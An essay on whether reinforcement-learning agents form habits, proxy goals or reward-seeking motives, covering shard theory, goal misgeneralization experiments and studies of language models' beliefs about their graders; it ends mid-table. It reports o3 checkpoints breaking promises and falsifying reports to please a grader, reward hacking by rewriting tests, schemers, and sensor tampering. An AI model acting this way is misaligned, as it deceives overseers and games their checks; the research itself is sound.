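The forager rarely tries the right-hand path, but this explains less of the delay than it seems to. Williams also describes a version of the rule that subtracts a baseline, such as the recent average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.99, an unrewarded trip to the left and a rewarded trip to the right each lower x by 0.0099a. The forager now learns from every choice, but the average change in x is the same as without the baseline.

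Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found the same sluggishness in a learner that was shown the reward every action would have earned. It played matching pennies, where it won by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner's regret was the amount by which it fell short of the best single action. With policy gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always lost, it grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. An older algorithm called Hedge had nearly constant regret in the same game, because it does not multiply each update by the action's current probability. Removing this factor from policy gradient, which took a one-line change, made it adapt faster.

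Hedge can be slow to adapt in some other tasks. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 steps, *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) found that Hedge slowed down markedly after a change, while another learning rule adjusted quickly. How long an agent sticks to an old choice therefore depends on its update rule and on the task. Two agents with identical payoffs can take very different amounts of time to switch, and it would be strange to conclude that the slower one likes the old choice more.

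### What an observer would get wrong about the forager

On this calculation, the forager would keep returning to a bare bush on the left even if it had no attachment to the place and did not expect the berries to come back. A forager trained until p = 0.999 would take about nine times as long to return to even odds as one trained until p = 0.99. Measuring desire by persistence would imply that the first forager wanted berries far more, though both had received a reward of 1 per meal.

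Thorns can mislead an observer even more. Suppose two equally long paths lead to the same food, and the left one crosses a thorn patch with a penalty of 0.5. Training makes the forager go right. The designer then replaces the thorns with soft copies that do no damage. Both paths now give the same reward, so the average change in x is 0, and nothing pushes the forager back towards the left path even with learning on. It may avoid the harmless patch indefinitely. All that remains of the penalty is a low probability of turning left at one fork. An observer would probably call this a lasting fear of thorns, though the forager may have no representation of thorns or damage.

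Choices between new pairs, the main test of a preference, seem harder to explain as habits. Thorndike held that a new situation can trigger the response to a similar old one. If the forager's network responds to the colour of a bush, it may approach red bushes anywhere, and its choices will look like a ranking with red at the top. On this view, the ranking summarises the forager's responses but does not cause them.

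Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target. He also starts from the fact that reward changes an agent whether or not the agent aims for it, but he expects training to produce goals as well as habits.

### Memory and models of the world

The case is strongest for an agent with one weight per choice, and critics object that few modern agents are so simple. Suppose the designer trains the forager in a world where the berries often change sides, and lets it sense which way it went last time and whether it found food. Training will then favour repeating a choice that led to food and switching after one that did not. Even with its weights frozen, this forager recovers from a swap after one failed trip. If food is unreliable even on the correct side, a network with a longer memory can wait for several failures before it switches. The factor p(1 − p) describes how quickly training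 changes the weights, so it does not limit how quickly an agent with memory can change its behaviour within an episode.

Large networks raise a further problem for this view, because a network trained with REINFORCE might learn a model of the world even though the algorithm doesn't contain one. If predicting the results of actions earns more reward, training can strengthen the parts of the network that make those predictions. Natural selection similarly produced animals that plan, although it has no foresight. Some researchers have looked for planning inside networks trained by model-free methods.

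Defenders of the habit view reply that behavior that depends on a longer history can still be a habit. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated an agent on a simplified version of the two-step choice between paths to a meadow and a marsh. The agent learned a fixed mapping from the events of the last trial to the next choice. For the forager, food in the meadow last time means go left, and food in the marsh means go right. The agent never looked ahead, but the usual analyses would have classed it as a planner, and it earned more reward than a standard model-free learner.

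This reply works well for short histories. But each trip has four possible combinations of choice and result, so ten trips have 1,048,576 possible histories, and a network that handles histories it was not trained on must be summarising them somehow. A second agent that Akam and colleagues simulated estimated which of the two places was currently better and mapped that estimate to an action. This agent represents a fact about the world, which is more than the plain habit view allows. It still does not represent what going left would lead to, so defenders can keep that part of their claim.

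Experimenters can distinguish such agents from planners by changing where each path leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task with occasional reversals of this kind. A forager that always goes left after finding food in the meadow will choose the wrong path once the left one leads mostly to the marsh. Defenders of the habit view could add recent changes in the paths to the list of things the agent responds to, but if they extend the list after every result, the view no longer predicts anything.

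Defenders of the habit view do better to state their predictions in advance. If the forager has only stored responses, it should adapt to the kinds of change that training included, or similar ones, and fail on others. A forager that trained with berries changing sides should cope with one more swap. But if training never changed what berries were worth, it should fail a devaluation test by still heading for the worthless berries. If it goes straight to the roots instead, habit alone is a poor explanation of what it learned.

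## The view that training gives the agent goals of its own

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, agrees with the habit view about what reward does, but thinks the agent ends up with goals of its own. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that rewarding an agent for putting away rubbish will tend to make it pursue tidiness, and that reward probably won't be its main goal. Likewise, he would expect the forager to pursue food.

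### What reward strengthens

Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. Several thoughts led to the first bite, including that the evening would be fun and the pizza shop was nearby. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which makes the person more likely to decide the same way in similar situations. Because the thoughts were about friends and pizza, the person comes to value both. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could instead become more interested in reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, but sees no reason to expect such thoughts in an agent that has only begun to learn.

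The REINFORCE rule shows how this could work in the forager. Suppose its tendency to go left at a fork depends on two detectors:

x = uB + vL.

B is 1 when there are berries on the left and 0 otherwise, L is defined the same way for red leaves, and u and v are adjustable weights. A trip to the left changes u by ar(1 − p)B and v by ar(1 − p)L. If there are no berries on the left, B is 0 and u stays the same, however large the reward. If berries and red leaves are both there, and a and p are both 0.5, a meal worth 1 raises each weight by 0.25. The reward number is not one of the forager's inputs, so neither weight is applied to it.

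Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this, because training can also create new computations. He still expects training to build on existing computations where it can, so an agent that already runs from wolves would easily learn to run from other large furry animals.

Turner defines a reward-seeking agent as one that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. To meet this definition, the forager would have to choose a button that raised its reward counter over a berry that did not. Some algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that this does not guarantee the forager would choose the button, because the proofs require far more exploration than a real agent can survive. Reward cannot strengthen pressing the button if the forager never presses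 it.

The agent might press the button by accident, and training would then make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. He thinks that an agent that pursues food will by then foresee that pressing the button would train it to neglect food, and so will leave the button alone. This reply holds only if the agent acquires its other goals before it can reach the button.

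Another argument that trained agents seek reward is that training selects agents that collect a lot of it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the forager earns reward only by eating, and all its food is red, training favours eating and approaching red things as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim.

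In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He thinks the main lessons hold more widely, but he expects the training method to affect which values an agent acquires. He had not analysed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning. He also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as planning to maximise reward, would take control of its reward.

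### Shard theory, step by step

Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, which they apply mainly to people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that forms through past rewards and becomes active in particular contexts. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), describes how shards might develop.

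The untrained forager moves at random. Eventually it steps onto a berry, and the reward strengthens whatever connected the sight of the berry with that step. After many meals, the network has a simple shard, a computation that moves the forager towards berries in view. The shard has no effect when no berry is in view, so at this stage the forager wanders until it sees one.

Shards can then join together. In Udell's example, a baby's crying brings a lollipop close enough for the baby to reach for it, and the sugar strengthens both the crying and the reaching. Similarly, if an agent walks towards red leaves, sees berries and goes to eat them, the meal strengthens both the walk towards the leaves and the move towards the berries. The combined shard influences behaviour in more situations than either part did alone.

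Udell expects simple agents to acquire many proxy goals in this way. If only berries feed the forager but red leaves always appear with them, u and v start at 0 and grow equally. When x reaches 4.6, each contributes 2.3, and the forager approaches leaves without berries 91% of the time. If the leaves are more conspicuous, so that L is 2 instead of 1, v grows twice as fast as u and its effect on x doubles again. The leaves then contribute 3.68 of the 4.6 and the berries 0.92. A forager that treats both sides alike would choose leaves on the left over berries on the right 94% of the time.

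Several shards can act at once. Suppose the forager has trained with berries alone and thorns alone, but never together. Berries on the left add 2.3 to x and thorns there subtract 3. When the forager first sees a berry behind thorns on the left, x is −0.7 and it goes left 33% of the time. If low energy raises the pull of berries to 4, x is 1 and it goes left 73% of the time. The meal gives a reward of 1 and the thorns a penalty of 0.5, so going left is worthwhile even when the forager is not hungry. It still usually avoids the thorns when it is not hungry because it learned about berries and thorns separately, although to an observer it would appear to be weighing hunger against injury.

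Further training on berries behind thorns would correct the balance. Udell also describes how shards might settle into stable values without further training, once they are sophisticated enough to plan. For example, a person might turn down a place at a leading law school because they foresee that it would make them more selfish. In shard theory's terms, their other values lead them to avoid experiences that would strengthen a competing one. Udell compares the process to a negotiation, whose ideal result would resemble pursuing a single weighted mixture of goals.

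The forager on the grid cannot do any of this, because it would need to predict its future training as well as the location of food. So the theory's account of simple proxies applies to it fairly directly, but the account of stable values is a conjecture about much more capable agents.

### Coins, shields and keys

The best-known early experiments on proxy goals date from 2021 and 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that kept their skills in new conditions but used them to pursue something other than what training had rewarded. One of their tests used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else.

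Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still navigated new levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made the coin invisible, and its agent scored almost the same as before.

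Shah and colleagues also built Monster Gridworld, which has a damage penalty. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. An apple earns +1 and a collision with a monster earns −1. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision brings no penalty and destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields earn no reward themselves. Monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't rely on outrunning them.

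Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200, then tested all of them for 200 steps. After about 25 steps, the agents had often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless. The agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples. Those trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

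The agents trained on short episodes could see the whole grid, including that no monsters were left. But monsters had almost always been present during training, so a tendency to collect shields whether or not monsters were present had reduced their reward very little. The penalty had made shields useful, and the agents still treated them as worth having after the danger was gone. The effect was partial, since the agents still collected some apples.

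Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern with keys. In their maze, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying. This looks more like an attraction to the appearance of keys than a plan to own them.

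### Allport on means that become ends

The psychologist Gordon Allport described a similar change in people. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. In his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for the sea years later as a rich banker, and a miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding when he has plenty. Allport called the remaining connection with the original motive historical, not functional.

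One of his animal examples resembles a damage penalty. An experimenter irritated rats' ears with a coating of collodion, which made the rats scratch and clean themselves, and repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the first treatment, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still scratching and cleaning themselves very often.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea, arguing that if means turn into motives, perfectly practised skills such as walking should become ever stronger drives. Allport answered that only unfinished skills and interests drive people. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver drives to get somewhere. A scientist's work is never complete, so it can keep driving them.

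This answer does not apply to Monster Gridworld. Those agents trained for at least 3 billion steps, until their performance stopped improving, and their pursuit of shields did not fade with mastery. Policy-gradient training also has nothing equivalent to the satisfaction of finishing something. As for Allport's scratching rats, it is hard to tell whether they had a motive or only a habit. He thought an animal with a real motive would overcome obstacles and select situations that suit the motive, and the rats' persistence alone does not show that they did either.

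### Which goal, if any?

An agent's behaviour in training is usually consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its behaviour in training had been equally consistent with pursuing yellow things, diagonal lines or only yellow diagonal lines.

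Further tests can rule out some candidates. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. Yet its learned value was highest just before the wall. PPO trains this value estimate alongside the policy, but the two had generalised differently, so the agent's learned values suggest a different goal (reaching the wall) from the one its movement suggests (going right).

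A tendency to keep moving right could be a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable a path is for an agent heading towards some goal with how probable it is for a device that reacts to what it meets. They constructed paths that led to a goal's old location, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced them. But the device could sense only the kind of square in front of it, while the agent had access to its position. A table with one stored move for every position could produce the same paths, and the test could then classify it as an agent. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, and say that their definition requires no inner representation of a goal.

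Looking inside the network gives stronger evidence. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and could redirect the network by changing a single activation. Its movements therefore depended on an internal record of the cheese's location, which a simple stimulus-response link would not need. But that record is not an estimate of the cheese's value, so a network like this could still fail a devaluation test.

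The result is also relevant to the complaint that shard theory predicts too little. Critics point out that it has no precise definition of a shard, and that almost any set of values could follow from some history of rewards. Defenders reply that the theory's assumptions are testable. Udell contrasts it with two rival theories. In one, an agent learns a single random proxy, and in the other, it always pursues reward. An agent with several goals that depend on context fits shard theory better than either rival. Another test is whether the order of training matters, as it did in the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

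These predictions do not yet specify which goals will form or how strong they will be. Udell himself thought the theory would probably not succeed. He could not explain why people get better at learning from old mistakes, sometimes long after any punishment. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds that the theory agrees well with research on conditioning but neglects top-down influences on what people learn to value.

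Other critics say that Turner's main point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already separated the objective used in training from any objective the trained system acquires. Langosco and colleagues credit the paper as perhaps one of the first to distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing the ability to act capably. Turner replies that his claim goes further, because he regards reward as a schedule that determines what training strengthens, not as a statement of the agent's goal.

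In a discussion of his essay, Lang, Pope and Grietzer show why this might matter with the example of an agent rewarded for winning a board game that only cooperative players can win. The agent is not rewarded for cooperation itself, but the reward still strengthens it. A designer could likewise replace the forager's penalty for touching thorns with a slowdown. The forager would then get fewer meals whenever it crossed thorns, and training could still teach it to stay away. Lang doubted that cooperation learned in this way would last once an agent became powerful, since powerful people often behave worse. One of Hubinger's co-authors regards the remaining disagreement as a matter of terminology. This is a fair point when predicting what the forager will do, because both sides expect its goals to depend on what its surroundings made useful.

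More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Agents became much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. But every coin still gave a reward of 10, so an agent that pursued coins would have behaved the same as one that pursued reward.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a penalty for each mistake, and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The agent could observe the rewards it had received. When the partner began visiting the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although it could have avoided the penalties by standing still. It may never have learned to treat penalties as a reason to distrust its partner, but it was not choosing its route by the reward it was getting.

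## The view that the agent comes to seek reward itself

People who expect trained agents to seek reward think that more capable agents will use the kind of information that the agent in the coloured-sphere experiment ignored. A more capable agent would work out what the training process rewards and do that, so it would leave a misleading partner as soon as following it no longer brought reward.

### What an agent must represent

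*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model, such as an automatic check during training or a monitor after release. A model that collects a lot of reward doesn't qualify unless it has an internal representation of the scoring process and its beliefs about that process affect what it does.

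The forager cannot meet this definition because it cannot distinguish eating a berry from earning a reward for eating one. It senses its position, energy and damage, but it cannot work out from these how the training process calculates reward. If its designer began to reward roots instead of berries, the forager could not find out, and its behaviour would change only as training changed its policy.

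A language model can make this distinction because it learns from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and some of that text explains how companies train and grade models. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the conflict and gives an even number.

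A terminal reward-seeker values reward or approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one seeks it as a means to something else. For example, an agent that cared only about berries might eat roots during training because it expected training to remove its taste for berries if it refused. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, since both do what they think the grader rewards while a grader is present. But the instrumental agent has no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect anything the agent cares about.

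This definition is much looser than Turner's, which requires an agent to prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A model can also meet it to different degrees in different situations. It might think about graders when it writes code, which training has often tested automatically, and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

### Why training might select for it

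*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, shares Turner's premise that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. It examines which motives would lead an agent to behave in ways that strengthen those motives. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Higher reward gives the motives behind the agent's actions more influence over its later behaviour.

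Reward-seeking does as well as any motive can under these conditions, because only reward determines which motives gain influence. But two other kinds of agent can do equally well. One is a schemer, which earns reward to keep its influence after training because it wants something it can get only that way. The other has a patchwork of narrower motives and rules that together produce high reward. A patchwork forager might have one rule for berries, another for thorns and a third for low energy.

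An agent that seeks reward itself usually earns slightly more of it than an agent with the goal its designer intended. For example, if some of the tests used in training are wrong, a coding agent that cares only about correct code will fail them, while a reward-seeker will write whatever passes. Training therefore favours the reward-seeker wherever the reward and the designer's intention differ.

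All three kinds of agent can earn the maximum reward, so other factors must determine which one training produces. A single general motive might take fewer of the network's parameters to store than a long list of rules, but rules are quicker to use because the agent doesn't have to reason about reward before every step. There are also far more long-term goals that would make an agent scheme than there are forms of reward-seeking. The result also depends on what the agent tries during training. According to the post, many current models probably finish training without discovering some ways of cheating that would have earned them more reward, and so stay closer to how they behaved before reinforcement learning.

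The main argument against a patchwork is that it fails in new surroundings. A rule about red leaves is useless on a grid without leaves, but an agent that can work out what the new grid rewards can act on that immediately. Each time this happens, training shifts influence towards the more general motive.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, extends the argument to motives close to reward-seeking. An agent might seek the total reward of the current episode, or it might seek only what strengthens its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, this second quantity is the return, the sum of all later rewards with the usual discounting:

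r₀ + gr₁ + g²r₂ + …

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 after five steps. An agent that seeks the episode's total reward waits for the larger reward. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the delayed reward adds only 0.89 to the return on the current action, so an agent that seeks this return takes the immediate reward. Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the two motives then lead to the same choices, and training gives no reason to expect one over the other.

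A third possibility is an agent that seeks influence over what it does after training, and gives up reward when necessary to keep that influence. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use an "honest test" to expose a reward-seeker. They would truthfully offer an AI control of its own training process in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, while an influence-seeker would decline because the developers might withdraw it if it accepted. If developers train against the agents that accept, the remaining agents may be influence-seekers or agents that have learned to distrust the offer.

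### How varied training could help a rare pattern win

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to examine when reward-seeking would take over. In the model, an agent attempts a task either by reasoning about reward or by using a heuristic for that task. Reasoning about reward is rare at first but succeeds more often. The heuristics improve with practice and can eventually do just as well, so reward-seeking takes over only if it spreads before they catch up.

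The update rule for the forager's fork gives a simplified version of this race. Let p be the probability that the agent reasons about reward, and d the amount by which doing so raises its chance of success. Success earns a reward of 1. The weight x that sets p then changes by ap(1 − p)d per attempt on average, and p changes by p(1 − p) times as much as x. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so p rises at each attempt by about

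ap²d.

A rare pattern grows extremely slowly because each attempt raises p by only adp². A small rise in p lowers 1/p by the rise divided by p², so 1/p falls by ad at each attempt.

Suppose the agent reasons about reward in one attempt in 1,000, so 1/p is 1,000. Let a and d both be 0.1, and suppose the heuristic catches up after 1,000 attempts, when d drops to 0. By then 1/p has fallen by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, to 990. The agent still reasons about reward in only about one attempt in 1,000, and training no longer makes that reasoning more common.

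Now suppose the agent trains on N tasks at once, and each change in its tendency to reason about reward carries over to every other task at half strength. The heuristics do not carry over at all. After 1,000 attempts at each task, 1/p has fallen by about

10 × (1 + 0.5(N − 1)).

This reaches 1,000 at about 200 tasks, and reward-seeking goes from rare to common. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at one attempt in 10,000, it takes about 2,000 tasks to become common. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its fuller model, where a log-log plot of the number of environments needed against the starting probability is roughly a straight line.

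The result depends on what carries over between tasks. If the heuristics also carried over at half strength, they would catch up sooner by the same factor, 1 + 0.5(N − 1), and the number of tasks would cancel out of this simplified calculation. A commenter on the post also points out that arithmetic probably generalises well across tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour many general skills, and reward-seeking has to compete with them.

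Some evidence suggests that equations of this kind describe real training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used one for the log-odds of a behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is x for the forager's fork. With a single constant fitted to one training run, the report's method predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements from before reinforcement learning also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. But these predictions are about behaviour, and a reward-seeker can behave the same way as a model with other motives.

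The agent's starting point matters a great deal when growth depends on p². Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* cites such "rich-get-richer" effects as one reason to study what a model is like before reinforcement learning begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, aims to use measurements instead of verbal arguments to study the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It introduces a mathematical framework for these pressures, Trait Selection Decomposition, which the researchers tested on a range of models and training methods.

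### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model seeks reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor way to test this, because models may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice.

They instead changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each claim about what an authority preferred, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the claim as true, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what the authority wanted but not how AI models responded, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

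The first version of the test did not work. A model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership changed its coding style after learning that EU law favored a different one, because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law. Similarly, a model could adopt a grader's preferred style because it believed users wanted it too.

The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while the leadership preferred single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If R₁ is the rate of double quotation marks in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the gap is

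ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. In most comparisons, the gaps matched the authority that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

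They then applied the test to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. The gaps between those other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less consistent on a set of realistic programming exercises.

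In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded task completion while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
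|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the belief that the grader valued honesty, which made the model keep its word. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

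These results are good evidence that o3's behaviour came to depend on what it believed about its grader, but they don't show why it tried to please the grader. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning recalls that others often responded to the early findings by calling the model "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", and were less concerned for that reason. An agent that cares only about the current episode has less reason to make long-term plans. But an instrumental reward-seeker with long-term plans could have produced the same results.

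### Cheating without reward as the goal

In response to such evidence, Turner argues that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grading, does not show that the model seeks reward. A model that rewrites a test so that its code passes may be pursuing passed tests, which training has rewarded many times, without thinking about reward at all. Højmark and colleagues make a similar distinction, using the example of a model that learns to mark difficult tests to be skipped.

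Their own results suggest that training to cheat can sometimes have a broader effect. They took a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack and had it choose between two interchangeable ways of building a list in code. Changing the model's beliefs about which method the grader preferred shifted its choices towards that method by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original model. Neither method is cheating, so a narrow trick for beating tests cannot easily explain the increase. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift only from 2 points to 15.

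This still falls short of Turner's definition. The o3 model that broke its promise both completed the task and pleased the grader, so it never had to choose between the two. The coding-style tests separate the grader's wishes from those of users and the leadership, but a model can follow the grader's style and still write working code, so it might be treating the grader's preferences as part of the job.

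In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The study was a course project, and the difference between the two models could have many causes, including how much reinforcement learning each received and how much information each had about its own training. The early o3 checkpoint also showed only a small effect on the honesty tests. Still, because Olmo 3 showed no increase, the evidence better supports the claim that reinforcement learning with automatic graders can make some models seek reward than the claim that it always does.

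### The body or the reading

A similar question arises for much simpler agents trained on a survival reward. The homeostatic forager earns reward when its drive falls, and the training process has to compute the drive from a sensor. Eating a berry raises the forager's energy, which raises the sensor reading, which produces reward. The forager could be pursuing energy, a high reading or reward, and it would behave the same way as long as each led to the next.

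Wireheading usually means that an agent takes control of its own reward signal, whereas sensor tampering changes a sensor's reading without changing the body. A comment on *Physics of RL* illustrates the difference between seeking reward and seeking good measurements with an agent rewarded according to a person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. An agent seeking reward itself would overwrite the reward signal, while one seeking good measurements might force the person to exercise endlessly, and neither would do much for the person's health.

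Tampering can earn more reward than looking after the body. Suppose the forager's energy is 4, its set point is 10 and its drive is the squared distance between them. Three meals could raise its energy to 6, 8 and then 10, for rewards of 20, 12 and 4. With g = 0.9, these are worth 34.04 at the start. If the forager instead jams the sensor at 10, it earns 36 in one step. It loses no reward if it later starves, because the reported drive is already 0 and cannot fall further. An agent that sought reward and understood this would jam the sensor, while one that wanted to keep its energy near 10 would eat.

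Training need not produce a forager that wants to tamper, but it may fail to eliminate one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of an agent that wants a high reward number in the log files, which only record the reward that training uses. Training will not strengthen this motive if the agent can edit the files, because editing them does not change the real reward. But an agent that cannot edit them has to earn real reward to get a high number, so training strengthens the motive along with the behaviour. Similarly, a forager that cares only about its energy reading can look after its body well until it gets access to the sensor.

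Tampering does not by itself show that an agent wants a high reading. Suppose the forager bumps into a rock and the sensor happens to stick at 10. The reward of 36 will make it more likely to bump into the rock again, and it may soon do so reliably without representing the sensor. An experimenter therefore has to look at what the agent does the first time it can tamper, before reward has taught it to.

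The agent also needs a second source of information about its body. If the sensor is its only evidence, it cannot tell low energy from a low reading, so the test does not work. The slowed forager gets some extra information from how far it moves, and a robot could have a separate voltmeter at its charging station.

Suppose such a robot learns, without receiving any reward, that a charger fills its battery but leaves its gauge reading low, and that a switch sets the gauge to full but leaves the battery unchanged. The experimenter then turns learning off and offers the robot both the charger and the switch for the first time. The battery has enough charge to last the test, because otherwise a robot that wanted a high reading for as long as possible would also have a reason to recharge. The experimenter then repeats the test with a fresh copy of the robot that has learned that reward now depends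 on the voltmeter instead of the gauge.

| What the robot pursues | Choice when it believes reward depends on its gauge | Choice when it believes reward depends on the voltmeter |
|---|---|---|
| A charged battery | Charger | Charger |
| A high gauge reading | Switch | Switch |
| Reward | Switch | Charger |

A robot that chose the switch in the first test and the charger in the second would be seeking reward. If it chose the charger both times, it would appear to be protecting its body, provided it understood both devices and had no stored habit of using chargers. A robot controlled by a language model might also choose the charger because it suspected a test and expected its developers to disapprove of tampering.

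## Does the trained agent pursue outcomes or repeat what worked?

A robot that used chargers out of habit would choose the charger in both versions of the gauge test, and so would a robot that wanted a charged battery. Psychologists had the same difficulty with rats that press a lever for food, because a hungry rat pressing a lever looks purposeful whether or not it expects food.

### Rats that learn to press a lever

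The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the devaluation test for this purpose. Experimenters can devalue food pellets either by letting rats eat their fill or by giving them lithium chloride after they eat some, which makes them sick. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that moderately trained rats then press the lever less than they would for food they still want, but rats with much more training keep pressing.

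The sickness version is especially informative because it teaches the rat nothing new about the lever. A rat that presses less afterward must have combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets made it ill.

Repetition alone doesn't always produce a habit. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats trained with a choice between two responses stayed goal-directed even after extensive training. Rats also form habits more readily when a lever press produces food only after some time has passed since the last reward than when every few presses produce food. On the first schedule, pressing twice as fast produces hardly any more food, so the rat may have less reason to connect its pressing with the food.

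### Attempts to create habits in people

For years, only one experiment had shown the same effect of overtraining in people. Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three, and then eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days adjusted their pressing less. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce this effect.

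| Task | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
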